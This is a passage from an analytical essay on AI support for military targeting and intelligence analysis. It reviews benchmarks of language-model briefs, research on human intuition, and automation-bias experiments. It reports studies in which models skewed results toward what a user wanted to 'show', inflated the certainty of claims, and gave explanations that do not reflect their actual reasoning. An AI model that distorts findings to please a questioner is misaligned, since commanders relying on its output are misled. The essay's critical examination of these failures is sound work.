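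Some errors are in the data before automated sorting begins. If the people who labelled the training pictures mistook tankers for launchers, the detector will learn to flag tankers, and a test that uses the same people's labels will count those alerts as correct. A database may also list a building as a barracks years after the soldiers left, and a detector that correctly recognises the building will not correct the entry. The officer in Global Security Review thinks an outdated record probably led to the strike on the school in Minab.

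Deception differs from all of these because the error is not random. An opponent who knows roughly what the sensors look for will try to make worthless objects look like targets and targets look harmless. A good decoy may fool several sensors at once, so the calculation for independent sensors no longer applies, and it is most misleading against a capable enemy.

### What language models add

Detectors work on images, but much intelligence is in writing. Language models let analysts, including Maven's users, question it in plain English, even if some of the reports are in a language they can't read. Search software is good at finding the right document. In *GeopoliticalQA*, Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues (2026) tested 15 search systems with almost 5,000 questions and a collection of 415 public reports by think tanks, international organisations and similar bodies. The best systems had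 the right report among their top results about 97 percent of the time.

Writing the answer was harder. The researchers gave six models the correct passages to rule out search errors. The best model still gave flawed answers to 28 percent of factual questions, 38 percent of comparisons, 47 percent of questions that needed an inference and 70 percent of questions about risk. About 9 percent of its answers contained facts or figures that the passages did not support.

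These percentages have several limitations. "Flawed" includes minor faults, another language model did the grading, and the six models are smaller and older than the leading commercial ones. The sample had 250 questions, and only about 4 percent of the benchmark's questions concern risk, so the 70 percent figure is probably based on around eleven answers.

The drop in performance from facts to inferences is more certain, because current models show it too. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, the planning step in which a staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a solution. Each model received ten to twelve invented documents about a crisis, some of them unconfirmed or contradictory, and wrote a brief. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 percent of the 1,257 requirements that planning experts had drawn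 up for the briefs. Across the models, the pass rate was 58 percent for points stated in one document, 49 percent for points that required combining several, and 33 percent for points a planner would have to infer. Giving the models more computing time to reason did not reliably help.

About 60 percent of the failures were omissions, and fewer than 2 percent were clearly false or unsupported statements. In one scenario, a table named seven partner governments. Claude Opus 5 cited the table three times in its brief but referred to the governments only as "willing regional partners." An officer who checked every sentence of that brief against the documents would find no errors but would still not know which governments to call. Another model's content filter cut off every brief mid-sentence in one scenario, without explanation.

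*MA-Bench* also counted specific mistakes, such as presenting an unconfirmed report as fact. In the part of the brief that lists known facts, the models made such mistakes in 44 percent of the cases where they could have. This is the least certain of the paper's main results. In a small sample also graded by four human planners, the planners found the most serious kind of mistake in about 9 percent of cases, while the grading model found it in 45 percent. The paper attributes the poor agreement to confusing wording and scoring of these items. Scale AI, which led the work, also sells a language-model product to armed forces. No human staff wrote briefs for comparison, so it is not known whether 62 percent is worse than a tired planning team would manage.

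Tactical problems may be harder for some models than others. *WARBENCH* (2026), which uses 136 scenarios from wars since 1945, reports that open-source models reason much worse when the terrain is complex or one side is far stronger.

### Lost doubt and lost sources

A summary can be wrong even if every fact in it comes from the original. If a model shortens "probably a launcher, moderate confidence" to "a launcher", it drops the judgement about the evidence, which is the part the targeting cell most needs.

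Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often models change the certainty of a claim when they rewrite single sentences from science and radiology. One radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for what the X-ray showed, and the model's paraphrase stated it as the explanation. Depending on the model and task, expressed certainty changed in 12.5 to 75 percent of the rewritten sentences, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse for medical text. One Claude model had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. Instructing the models to preserve the doubt helped but did not solve the problem.

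Human writers also inflate findings. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which media coverage written by people inflated about 30 percent of scientific findings. The models Belem and colleagues tested were mostly small, and none of the text was intelligence reporting. Still, an intelligence finding may be rewritten for a summary, a target file and a commander's briefing, and each rewrite could drop a qualifier such as "probably."

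The origin of a claim can disappear in the same way. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 261 situation reports that models wrote from social media posts with 121 by humanitarian organisations, covering five disasters. The machine reports gave less information about their date, issuing body and authority in all 12 comparisons. Social media posts rarely contain such details, so the models had little to copy. But without them, nobody can tell how old a claim is or whether two reports rest on one source that the fusion software has counted twice.

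Asking the model why it reached a conclusion may not help. Probasco and colleagues write that language models can generate explanations that fit what the user expects but don't reflect how the model arrived at its recommendation. They cite research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

### Agreement with the questioner

The wording of a question can also change the answer. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, gave 14 models simulated data on hospital prices after a merger, with a known price rise built in. Some prompts said "I want to determine whether" hospitals raise prices, while others said "I want to show that" they did, or did not. Given the same data, several leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, reported a much smaller rise when the user wanted to show that there was none. The models that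 were most accurate with the neutral wording often changed their answers the most.

The model may well have produced this result because a request to "show" something is an instruction, but that doesn't make the answer safer to use. A targeting officer who types "find the evidence that this building is a command post" has given the same sort of instruction, and the commander who reads the output may never see the question. Newer models might behave differently, although in this study the later releases tended to be more accurate and less stable.

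Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically why giving someone only examples chosen to fit her current theory is dangerous, even when every example is true. If she treats them as ordinary evidence, she becomes more certain without getting any closer to the truth. They tested the idea with a version of a classic puzzle. In the original, a person sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to guess the rule behind them. Someone who suspects "even numbers that rise by two" can keep collecting examples like 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24 without ever learning that the rule is simply "rising numbers." Similarly, an analyst who asks for evidence that a building is a command post may get real examples of visits by officers and miss the hundreds of visits by parents with children.

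### What software can check and what its data lack

Software is well suited to checks whose answer is already in the files. It can tell in a fraction of a second whether two documents give the same coordinates, whether the newest image of a building is three years old, or whether a name on the target list is also on the no-strike list. If reports keep their source labels, it can also find those based on the same intercept. Most of this needs only ordinary database software, which doesn't make up information or become less accurate when checks are repetitive.

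A program can also quickly compare two images of the same place and detect a new wall or an empty car park, but the result needs more interpretation. Airwars warns that such programs may struggle to tell threats from ordinary variation, and in its story they flag twelve sites in a month. An image can show a new wall, but not whether its owner built it to protect soldiers or to keep children off the road.

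Readers of Kumar's machine-written reports couldn't tell from the text how much information was missing. The reports covered the expected topics about as fully as the professional ones, according to one of the grading models, but for the three main disasters they contained only 5 to 11 percent of the figures in official reports from the same day. Most of the official figures had never appeared in the source posts, while nearly all the figures in the machine-written reports had, so invention was not the main cause of the discrepancy.

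A targeting system has the same weakness. If it uses phones to estimate how many people are in a building, it will miss small children, who don't carry them. Forecasts of what an enemy will do go further beyond the data, and Probasco and colleagues suggest wording that would make this clear. The screen could show that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90 percent of past cases with the same indicators, instead of "there is a 90% chance of an uprising." An officer can then ask how many past cases there were and whether they resemble this one.

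Software can warn the staff that a building's record is three years old, but it cannot determine from that record what has happened since. To find out, someone has to get a new image, call a person who knows the town, or keep a drone overhead long enough to see who goes in.

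## What human intuition is and when it can be trusted

Someone who has a few minutes and an incomplete file to judge what a building is used for will rely heavily on intuition. The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman spent their careers on opposite sides of the debate over whether that is wise. Klein studied experts whose quick judgements saved lives, while Kahneman ran experiments in which quick judgements went wrong. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they reported that, to their surprise, they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the work offers regular cues and the expert has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them.

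### How fire commanders decide

In 1985 the US Army wanted better decision aids for its battlefield staffs, so it hired Klein to find out how skilled people decide when they have almost no time. He chose fire commanders, who direct the crews and equipment at a fire. The first commander he interviewed told him, "I don't make decisions," according to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025).

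For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 difficult incidents. The researchers identified 156 points at which an officer could have done something else. At 127 of these, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what normally works. Officers weighed options against each other at only 18, and had to invent a response at the other 11. They made most of the decisions in under a minute.

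Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. The commander recognises what kind of fire it is, and one plausible action comes to mind. He then imagines carrying it out. He might picture a crew taking a hose up the stairs and realise that the stairs could burn through behind them. If the plan works in his imagination, he gives the order. If it has a flaw, he adjusts it, and if he can't fix it, he imagines the next most plausible action. He stops at the first one that will do, without looking for the best. Recognising the fire and thinking of an action is intuitive, but imagining how the action would go is deliberate and takes some effort.

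In the study's best-known case, recognition failed. A fire officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the source of the fire at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He sensed that something was wrong but didn't know what, and ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense," while Klein and his co-authors thought he had noticed that heat, sound and water weren't behaving as they do in an ordinary house fire. Similarly, an analyst who feels that a convoy "looks wrong" has good reason to look again but has not yet identified what it is.

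White argues that systems like those developed under Project Maven have in effect automated Klein's recognition step. A reader replied that Klein's model involves more than matching a pattern. The expert also notices when something expected is missing, imagines how an action could fail, and builds a story that explains the situation. The basement fire supports the reader's point, because software that labelled the scene "house fire, seat at the rear" would have reinforced the first impression that the officer needed to abandon.

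Admirers of the study often leave out its limits. The officers described events from memory, some more than five years old. They seldom remembered having had alternatives, so the interviewers often had to infer or suggest them. Klein and colleagues studied how the officers decided and did not assess whether the decisions were correct, though they noticed some errors of judgement. A fire at an oil pumping station was unlike anything the local crews had seen. The commanders there compared options at 8 of 22 decision points, against 10 of 134 in all the other incidents, and eventually brought in consultants.

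### Kahneman's evidence against confident experts

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and watched them in field tests. He felt he knew each candidate and could tell how well they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He later named this feeling the illusion of validity.

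One review that Kahneman and Klein cite covers 136 comparisons between experts' judgements and simple mechanical rules, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The rules did better in 63, the experts in 8, and there was no clear difference in 65. The experts' inconsistency explains much of the gap. In another study, 29 clinicians judged from test profiles which of 861 patients were psychotic. The researcher built a statistical model of how each clinician used the test scores. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because a model always gives the same answer for the same profile.

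People who rely on intuition can also answer an easier question than the one they were asked. People who hear that a student could read fluently at four tend to guess that her university grades are as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly related. Similarly, an officer who has to judge how likely a truck is to be a launcher can instead judge how much it looks like one, ignoring how rare launchers are.

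A wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. People's confidence depends largely on whether their evidence is consistent, so several weak reports that repeat each other can make someone very sure. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an intuition by the kind of work and the person's history of learning it, rather than by how confident the person is.

### Two tests for an expert's intuition

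Their first test is whether the environment has validity, meaning stable relationships between things a person can observe and what happens next. A building about to collapse in a fire usually shows signs of it, but public information gives almost no clue to a share's future price, because traders have already acted on anything useful. A valid environment can still be uncertain. The two authors put warfare in the same class as poker, where good moves improve the odds but often lose.

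The second test is whether the person has had the chance to learn the signs, which takes long practice and quick, clear feedback. Misleading feedback is worse than none. An early twentieth-century physician was known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true. A targeting staff could be misled in a similar way if it counted everyone killed in a strike as a fighter unless someone proved otherwise, because each strike would then appear to confirm the judgement behind it.

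A person's intuition may pass both tests in one task and fail them in another, even within the same job. Auditors, for example, are good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but may be much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions.

A 1992 review that Kahneman and Klein draw on lists photo interpreters among the professions with real expertise, and intelligence analysts among those that perform poorly. Many people do both jobs. Recognising a type of vehicle, such as a launcher, in a photograph passes the first test, because its shape is fairly stable and the picture stays still. It can also pass the second if instructors use old images in which someone has confirmed what the vehicle was. Judging what the driver intends is a different task, because drivers have many reasons to park under a bridge and the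 analyst may never learn which one was true. After years of identifying vehicles correctly, she may feel just as sure about drivers' intentions.

A missile-defence operator works with speed, height and direction, which follow regular physical patterns. But most operators never see a real attack, so they get little feedback on how well they would recognise one. They see a great deal of ordinary traffic and practise on simulated missiles, from which they can learn only what the simulation's designers knew to include. An experienced operator therefore has a solid basis for sensing that a track is unusual for a stretch of coast, but much less experience to draw on in judging that it is hostile.

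Strategic forecasters can fail both tests. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, published in 2005, experienced experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task rather than the experts, since large historical developments are too complex to foresee. Forecasters also get feedback years late, when what they meant is easy to dispute. Forecasts over a few months may be more reliable, judging by one intelligence service's records.

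### HMS Gloucester, 1991

Klein's *Sources of Power* (1998) describes an incident on 25 February 1991, when the British destroyer HMS Gloucester was protecting the American battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait and Iraqi forces launched a Silkworm anti-ship missile from the shore. Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley, who was in charge of air defence, saw a new radar contact and felt almost at once that it was a missile, but he couldn't say why. American A-6 attack aircraft had been returning over the same coast at similar speeds, sometimes with their identification equipment switched off, and they looked much the same on his screen.

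Riley thought he had seen the contact accelerate, but the recordings showed no acceleration. Klein and his colleagues worked out another explanation. The missile flew lower than the aircraft, so radar echoes from the land hid it for longer, and it first appeared farther out to sea than an A-6 would have. Someone who had watched aircraft cross that coast day after day could have noticed the odd starting point without realizing it.

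This account is plausible, and the intuition it describes passes both of the 2009 tests, at least for spotting something out of the ordinary. Reports of the missile's height range from 375 to about 1,000 feet, which is low enough to fit the account. But Klein reached the explanation afterwards, when he knew that Riley had been right. A proper test would have given Riley a series of unlabelled tracks and counted how many missiles and aircraft he identified correctly.

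Riley also had evidence beyond a feeling by the time he fired. In Klein's account, he had asked for a height reading from a second radar, and it came back low. The reported timing allows for this check. An Associated Press report, reproduced on the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, quotes a Royal Navy commander saying that the ship fired less than 50 seconds after detection. The figure of 89 seconds that also circulates covers the time until the missile was destroyed, so the two don't conflict.

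The danger to the Missouri is harder to establish. *Gulf War*, a British news report (Nicholson, 1991), put the missile less than 30 seconds from impact. According to the official caption of a painting of the attack, which the blog also reproduces, flares and metal chaff confused the missile's guidance. The missile crossed close behind the battleship before Gloucester shot it down. Riley identified the missile correctly, but if the caption is right, the Missouri might have survived even if Gloucester had not fired.

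### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. Soviet satellites reported the launch of an American nuclear missile, then four more. Petrov judged in less than five minutes that the warning was false. Forden, Podvig and Postol think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into a satellite's infrared sensors (*Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, 2001).

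Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. His training had taught him that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, but the satellite system reported only five. The system had entered service that year, and he knew it had flaws. Soviet ground radars showed nothing. But the system rated the warning highly reliable, and more than 30 computer checks confirmed it, according to the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*.

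Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The radars could see missiles only well after launch, so the lack of a radar detection in the first minutes proved little. The computer checks were not 30 independent confirmations if they all processed the same satellite signal. The number of missiles was a better clue, but only if the Americans planned to attack as Soviet instructors expected. A small first strike on the Soviet leadership would have looked much like what Petrov saw.

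Petrov may have underrated the base rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a missile warning system gives one serious false alarm a year and a real surprise attack comes once in fifty years. Then only one alarm in 51, about 2 percent, is real, before anyone looks at the number of missiles. Petrov was far less confident that the alarm was false than that rate would justify. "I was only 50/50," he told the Associated Press in an interview published by the Los Angeles Times as *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

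His judgement is therefore a poor example of intuition in Klein's sense. He also spoke of a "funny feeling in my gut," but he had never seen a nuclear attack, so he could not have recognised one from experience. Most of what he described is very fast reasoning about whether a machine was reliable, by someone with a technical background in the system.

The popular claim that Petrov saved the world also goes beyond the evidence. The alert had gone up the chain automatically, and he could neither order a launch nor stop one. Pavel Podvig, who co-wrote the 2001 article, tells Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that false alarms were fairly common and that "nobody would've pressed the button" on such information. The retired Russian general Vladimir Dvorkin likewise told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for the radars. Yet the 2001 article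 called the incident "all but disastrous," and Podvig still thinks it took courage to contradict a warning system the Soviet military was so proud of.

### Why famous hunches are weak evidence

Petrov's account of the night changed with retelling, though the differences matter little in themselves. He says "I was not sweating" in the Sun Journal, but was "drenched in sweat" in the South China Morning Post. In the 2001 article he took no action, but in the Associated Press account he reported a false alarm to his commander. Riley sincerely remembered an acceleration that never happened. Neither man's account of his own reasons is therefore enough to establish what guided him.

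The larger problem is that writers retell these two cases because the officers were right. If 100 operators each tossed a coin to decide about an ambiguous contact, about 50 would be right, and some of them would later remember having had a hunch. Wrong hunches turn up in accident investigations, such as the one after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, or go unrecorded. To learn how reliable an operator's intuition is, someone would have to write down every hunch before the answer is known and count the misses. The Gloucester and Petrov cases show that a person can catch something a routine or a machine has missed, but without such a record nobody can tell how often that happens.

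### How accurate intelligence analysts are

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, argued in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that analysts see the world through mindsets, sets of expectations that are "quick to form but resistant to change." Analysts can't work without these mindsets, which let experienced analysts make sense of fragments of information. But mindsets can also lead them astray, because people tend to fit new information into the picture they already have. Heuer cites an experiment in which people watched a blurred image slowly come into focus. Those who started with a very blurred version needed a clearer picture to recognise the object than those who started with a less blurred one, because they had already formed a wrong guess.

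More information doesn't necessarily improve judgment. Heuer also describes a study in which eight experienced horse-racing handicappers predicted results using the 5, 10, 20 and then 40 pieces of information they considered most useful. On average they were no more accurate with 40 than with 5, but their confidence rose steadily. The sample was small, but the result agrees with what Kahneman and Klein say about confidence. A targeting officer with access to 179 data sources has far more opportunity than the handicappers had to collect reassuring detail.

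Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what later happened. The analysts were good at telling events that would occur from those that wouldn't, and senior analysts did better than junior ones. Their main fault was expressing more doubt than their accuracy warranted, particularly on harder questions.

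These results are compatible with Tetlock's. The Canadian analysts mostly looked months ahead instead of decades, and they largely chose which questions to answer, which can make a record look better. The forecasts also came from written reports that colleagues could review, so the study measures a careful process and provides little evidence about snap judgements. It shows that a service can measure its analysts' accuracy if they state their probabilities as numbers.

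Heuer's own remedy was analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every reasonable explanation, sets the evidence against each one in a table, and looks for evidence that rules explanations out. For the truck under the bridge, the explanations might be a launcher, a fuel tanker and a decoy. The truck's length fits all three, so it doesn't help the analyst choose between them, however strongly it first suggested a launcher. A visit to a filling station would count against the decoy.

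The method is sensible in theory but has done poorly in tests. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, gave a probability problem with a known answer to analysts who had just learned the technique and to others from the same cohort who hadn't. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Simple arithmetic worked much better. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaging them across analysts cut the error by 61 percent. An artificial problem can't reproduce months of work on a real country, and practice might improve the technique, but for now a completed table doesn't prove that the judgement behind it is sound.

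### What experts do with more time

Experts can benefit from extra time to think even if, as Klein's model holds, their first idea is usually workable. *The Role of Intuition and Deliberative Thinking in Experts' Superior Tactical Decision-Making* (Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues, 2012) tested this with chess players, whose moves a computer can score. It compared the move that players first preferred with the one they chose after thinking. The later choice was better for both experts and weaker players, on easy problems as well as hard ones.

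Trying to be analytical is less useful when time is short. Klein and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people who had learned formal decision methods did better when they had enough time, but there was no sign that the methods helped under tight time limits. A staff with 90 seconds probably shouldn't spend them filling in a table of hypotheses.

A chess player can decide better just by thinking longer, because all the relevant information is on the board. A targeting cell often lacks some of the information it needs, and ten more minutes with the same old photograph may only make the staff more confident. The commander also needs time for the second half of Klein's model, which is to imagine the action and look for what could go wrong. Recognition takes only a moment, so a very short deadline mainly reduces the time for this check.

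### Loss of practice

Intuition depends on practice, and software that does the recognising can take that practice away. The clearest evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced software that highlights possible growths in the bowel. In examinations without the software, the doctors found growths that can turn cancerous in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

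Pilots who rely on automation seem to lose some skills and keep others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and switched off the automation. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display. If imagery analysts are like pilots, they may keep recognising vehicles well enough but lose the habit of asking what a vehicle is doing there.

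Riley could notice an odd track because he had watched so many normal ones. An analyst who sees only what a detector has flagged does not get that experience. Someone who looks at suspected launchers all day never learns what the ordinary vehicles in the province look like, and so has little to compare a strange one with.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, are more optimistic about intuition. They argue that a person can get to know a system whose inner workings neither users nor developers can follow, much as a handler gets to know an animal. The person learns how the system usually behaves, what its limits are and how to recognize signs of trouble. They conclude that training should build character and experience as well as technical knowledge, because no rulebook can list everything that matters in a decision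 to use force.

They also treat judgement as a resource that runs down with fatigue and overload. They argue that a commander should by default leave an opaque system switched off, and delegate to it only if she would otherwise run out of judgement before the important decisions are over. If judgement were a meter running from 100 to 0, a commander who delegated during the day should finish it close to 0, or else she delegated too early. This is their main answer to the worry about lost skills, because a commander who seldom delegates stays in practice. They admit that they have no sure remedy if the same task is always delegated first.

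The argument is philosophical, offers no data, and has weak points when judged against the 2009 conditions. A handler learns about one animal over years, with immediate feedback. Wood and Rebera acknowledge that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, after which the user's feel for its habits may be out of date. Feedback on the system's errors can be slow or missing, especially when it misses a target or a strike destroys the evidence. The plan also requires a tired commander to estimate how much judgement she has left, and people are bad at noticing when their own judgement is failing. If she used nearly all of it by the end of the day, she would have no reserve for a surprise. In Wood and Rebera's best example, a security system flags a man as a threat, and a human reviewer looks at the video and sees that he has no weapon. The reviewer needs no special feel for the machine;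 he catches the error because he has independent evidence and time to look at it.

White suggests a more practical defence against the loss of skill, in which commanders randomly order staffs to reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine-made plan. Imagery analysts could similarly work through some unflagged images without the detector and learn the answers soon afterwards. This would take time, and someone would have to establish what the objects really were, but it would give analysts the prompt feedback that intuition needs and show their commanders how often each analyst's first impression is right.

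## How people approve or reject a machine's recommendation under time pressure

An officer reviewing a machine's recommendation can err by relying on it more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or by rejecting it even though it is the better guide (algorithm aversion). In most experiments that vary the time available, hurried people follow the machine more. This improves their results when the machine is usually right, but it can also lead them to accept more of its mistakes.

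### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, which researchers call an error of commission. For example, an officer might approve a strike on a truck that the machine has labeled a launcher, although the picture shows it carrying logs. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. If a search of the no-strike list finds nothing at an address, a busy officer may take that as proof that the building is unprotected, even though it contains a clinic that nobody added to the list.

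Errors of commission are easier to test than errors of omission, because a researcher can plant wrong advice and count how many people follow it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured only errors of commission in what it calls the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. The military evidence is therefore especially thin on errors of omission, such as the clinic missing from the list.

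Algorithm aversion is also dangerous. If the software correctly labels a truck a fuel tanker, but an officer who expects a launcher overrules it, the crew may kill a civilian driver.

### Why a reliable machine is harder to check

Suppose a machine classifies trucks correctly 95 percent of the time, a reviewer working alone manages 80 percent, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases, the machine will be right and the reviewer wrong 190 times, and the reverse will happen 40 times. They disagree in those 230 cases, and the machine is right in 83 percent of them. A reviewer who always defers to the machine gets 950 cases right, compared with 800 for one who always overrules it. But deferring lets through all 50 of the machine's errors, including the 40 that the reviewer would have spotted.

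| Machine's accuracy | Disagreements per 1,000 cases | Machine right when they disagree | Machine errors the reviewer could spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 320 | 50% | 160 |
| 95% | 230 | 83% | 40 |
| 99% | 206 | 96% | 8 |

As the machine becomes more accurate, the reviewer has less reason to think it is wrong when they disagree. With the most accurate machine in the table, she would have to investigate 206 disagreements to find eight errors, and the machine would be right in about 96 percent of those disagreements. Investigating them all may well be worth doing if each error is a strike on the wrong people, but it takes time.

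Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. Users who see an error only once a week, rather than every few minutes, become less alert and come to see checking as a waste of effort.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer forms her own opinion of every truck. If she sees the machine's label first, she may never notice that she would have disagreed.

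### The nine-country experiment

Much of the earlier research on automation bias used small American samples or pilots. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a military task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries (the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia). Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape and practised on five pictures, with no time limit and immediate feedback. They then judged ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each.

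After most answers, an adviser gave an opinion and the participant could change their answer. The researchers randomly presented the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They also varied whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its advice was right or wrong.

Participants switched their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. How often they switched on an AI's advice depended on what they knew about AI in general. Horowitz and Kahn combined questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. They estimate that people at the bottom of the index switched 20 percent of the time, people in the middle 25 percent and people at the top 16 percent. They attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They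 suggest that beginners distrust AI, people with some exposure trust it too much, and people who know it well have learned its limits.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it counts all switches, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so someone who switches less is not necessarily judging better. Horowitz and Kahn do have some evidence that judgment improves with AI background. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the accuracy of switching rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. The downturn at the top of the curve also rests on relatively few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1.

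Participants did little better than chance on the five practice pictures, averaging 2.65 correct when guessing would have given 2.5. Those who got none right later switched to the AI's answer more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got all five right. Taking advice is sensible when you are close to guessing, so the experiment may overstate how readily a trained imagery analyst would accept the AI's advice.

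Participants were about 3 percentage points more likely to switch in the harder rounds. These rounds had a shorter time limit, hid more of the aircraft, and always came after the easier ones, so any of these differences could explain the increase.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

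| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, attitudes to AI, AI background and practice scores. Its percentages are about twice as high as those in the second row mainly because it counts only the trials with wrong advice, which were roughly half of the total. Dividing the cadets' 20 errors by those roughly 258 trials, instead of all 516, gives nearly 8 percent, close to the regression's figure. The cadets' true rate could plausibly lie between 4.4 and 12.1 percent and the civilians' between 15.0 and 21.3 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

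These numbers may understate the cadets' advantage, because a participant can switch to a wrong answer only after giving a right one. During practice, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 percent. If their first answers in the timed rounds were about as accurate, wrong advice made the cadets abandon about 11 percent of their right answers and the civilians about 35 percent.

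Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. Their regression offers little direct support for this, because neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. Other differences between the groups may have mattered. The cadets were all American and 72 percent male, while the civilians came from nine countries and were 43 percent male. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, for a tiny bonus on their course grade, and these volunteers may have been more conscientious than the cadets who didn't.

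The civilians had also answered in 2022, three years earlier, when far fewer people had used AI chatbots. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft's wings doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true of identifying the aircraft, but people's willingness to accept an AI's identification may well have changed over those three years.

The figures for rejected right advice are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they switch their answer. A cadet who answers "enemy" and then hears the AI say "enemy" has no answer to change, and the number of trials suggests that the 44.4 percent includes such cases. Four of the nine versions of a round had AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 trials with it, close to the 516 in the table. The advice was right in about 260 of these, and 229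 of those count as rejections. Since the cadets were good at the task, most of the 229 were probably cases where the cadet already agreed with the machine.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a cadet who disagrees with the advice and keeps her answer may simply be confident in what she saw. The experiment therefore doesn't show that cadets reject good advice 11 times as often as they follow bad advice, although the raw counts give that impression.

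Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-founded trust. A tested system probably is more accurate in real life, but in the experiment the description had no connection to whether the advice was right. A headquarters will presumably describe every system it fields as tested, so relying on that description would not help an officer recognise when a system is wrong.

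The participants were students identifying aircraft, with no lives at stake and no commander waiting for an answer. They also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Maven user often sees a yellow box around a vehicle before forming an opinion about it. Experiments that vary the time limit suggest that this order matters.

### What a shorter deadline changes

Doctors provide some of the best evidence on hurried experts. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. They judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, the same images with an estimate from a real AI detector. About half of the detector's estimates were very accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. In each round, the experts had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

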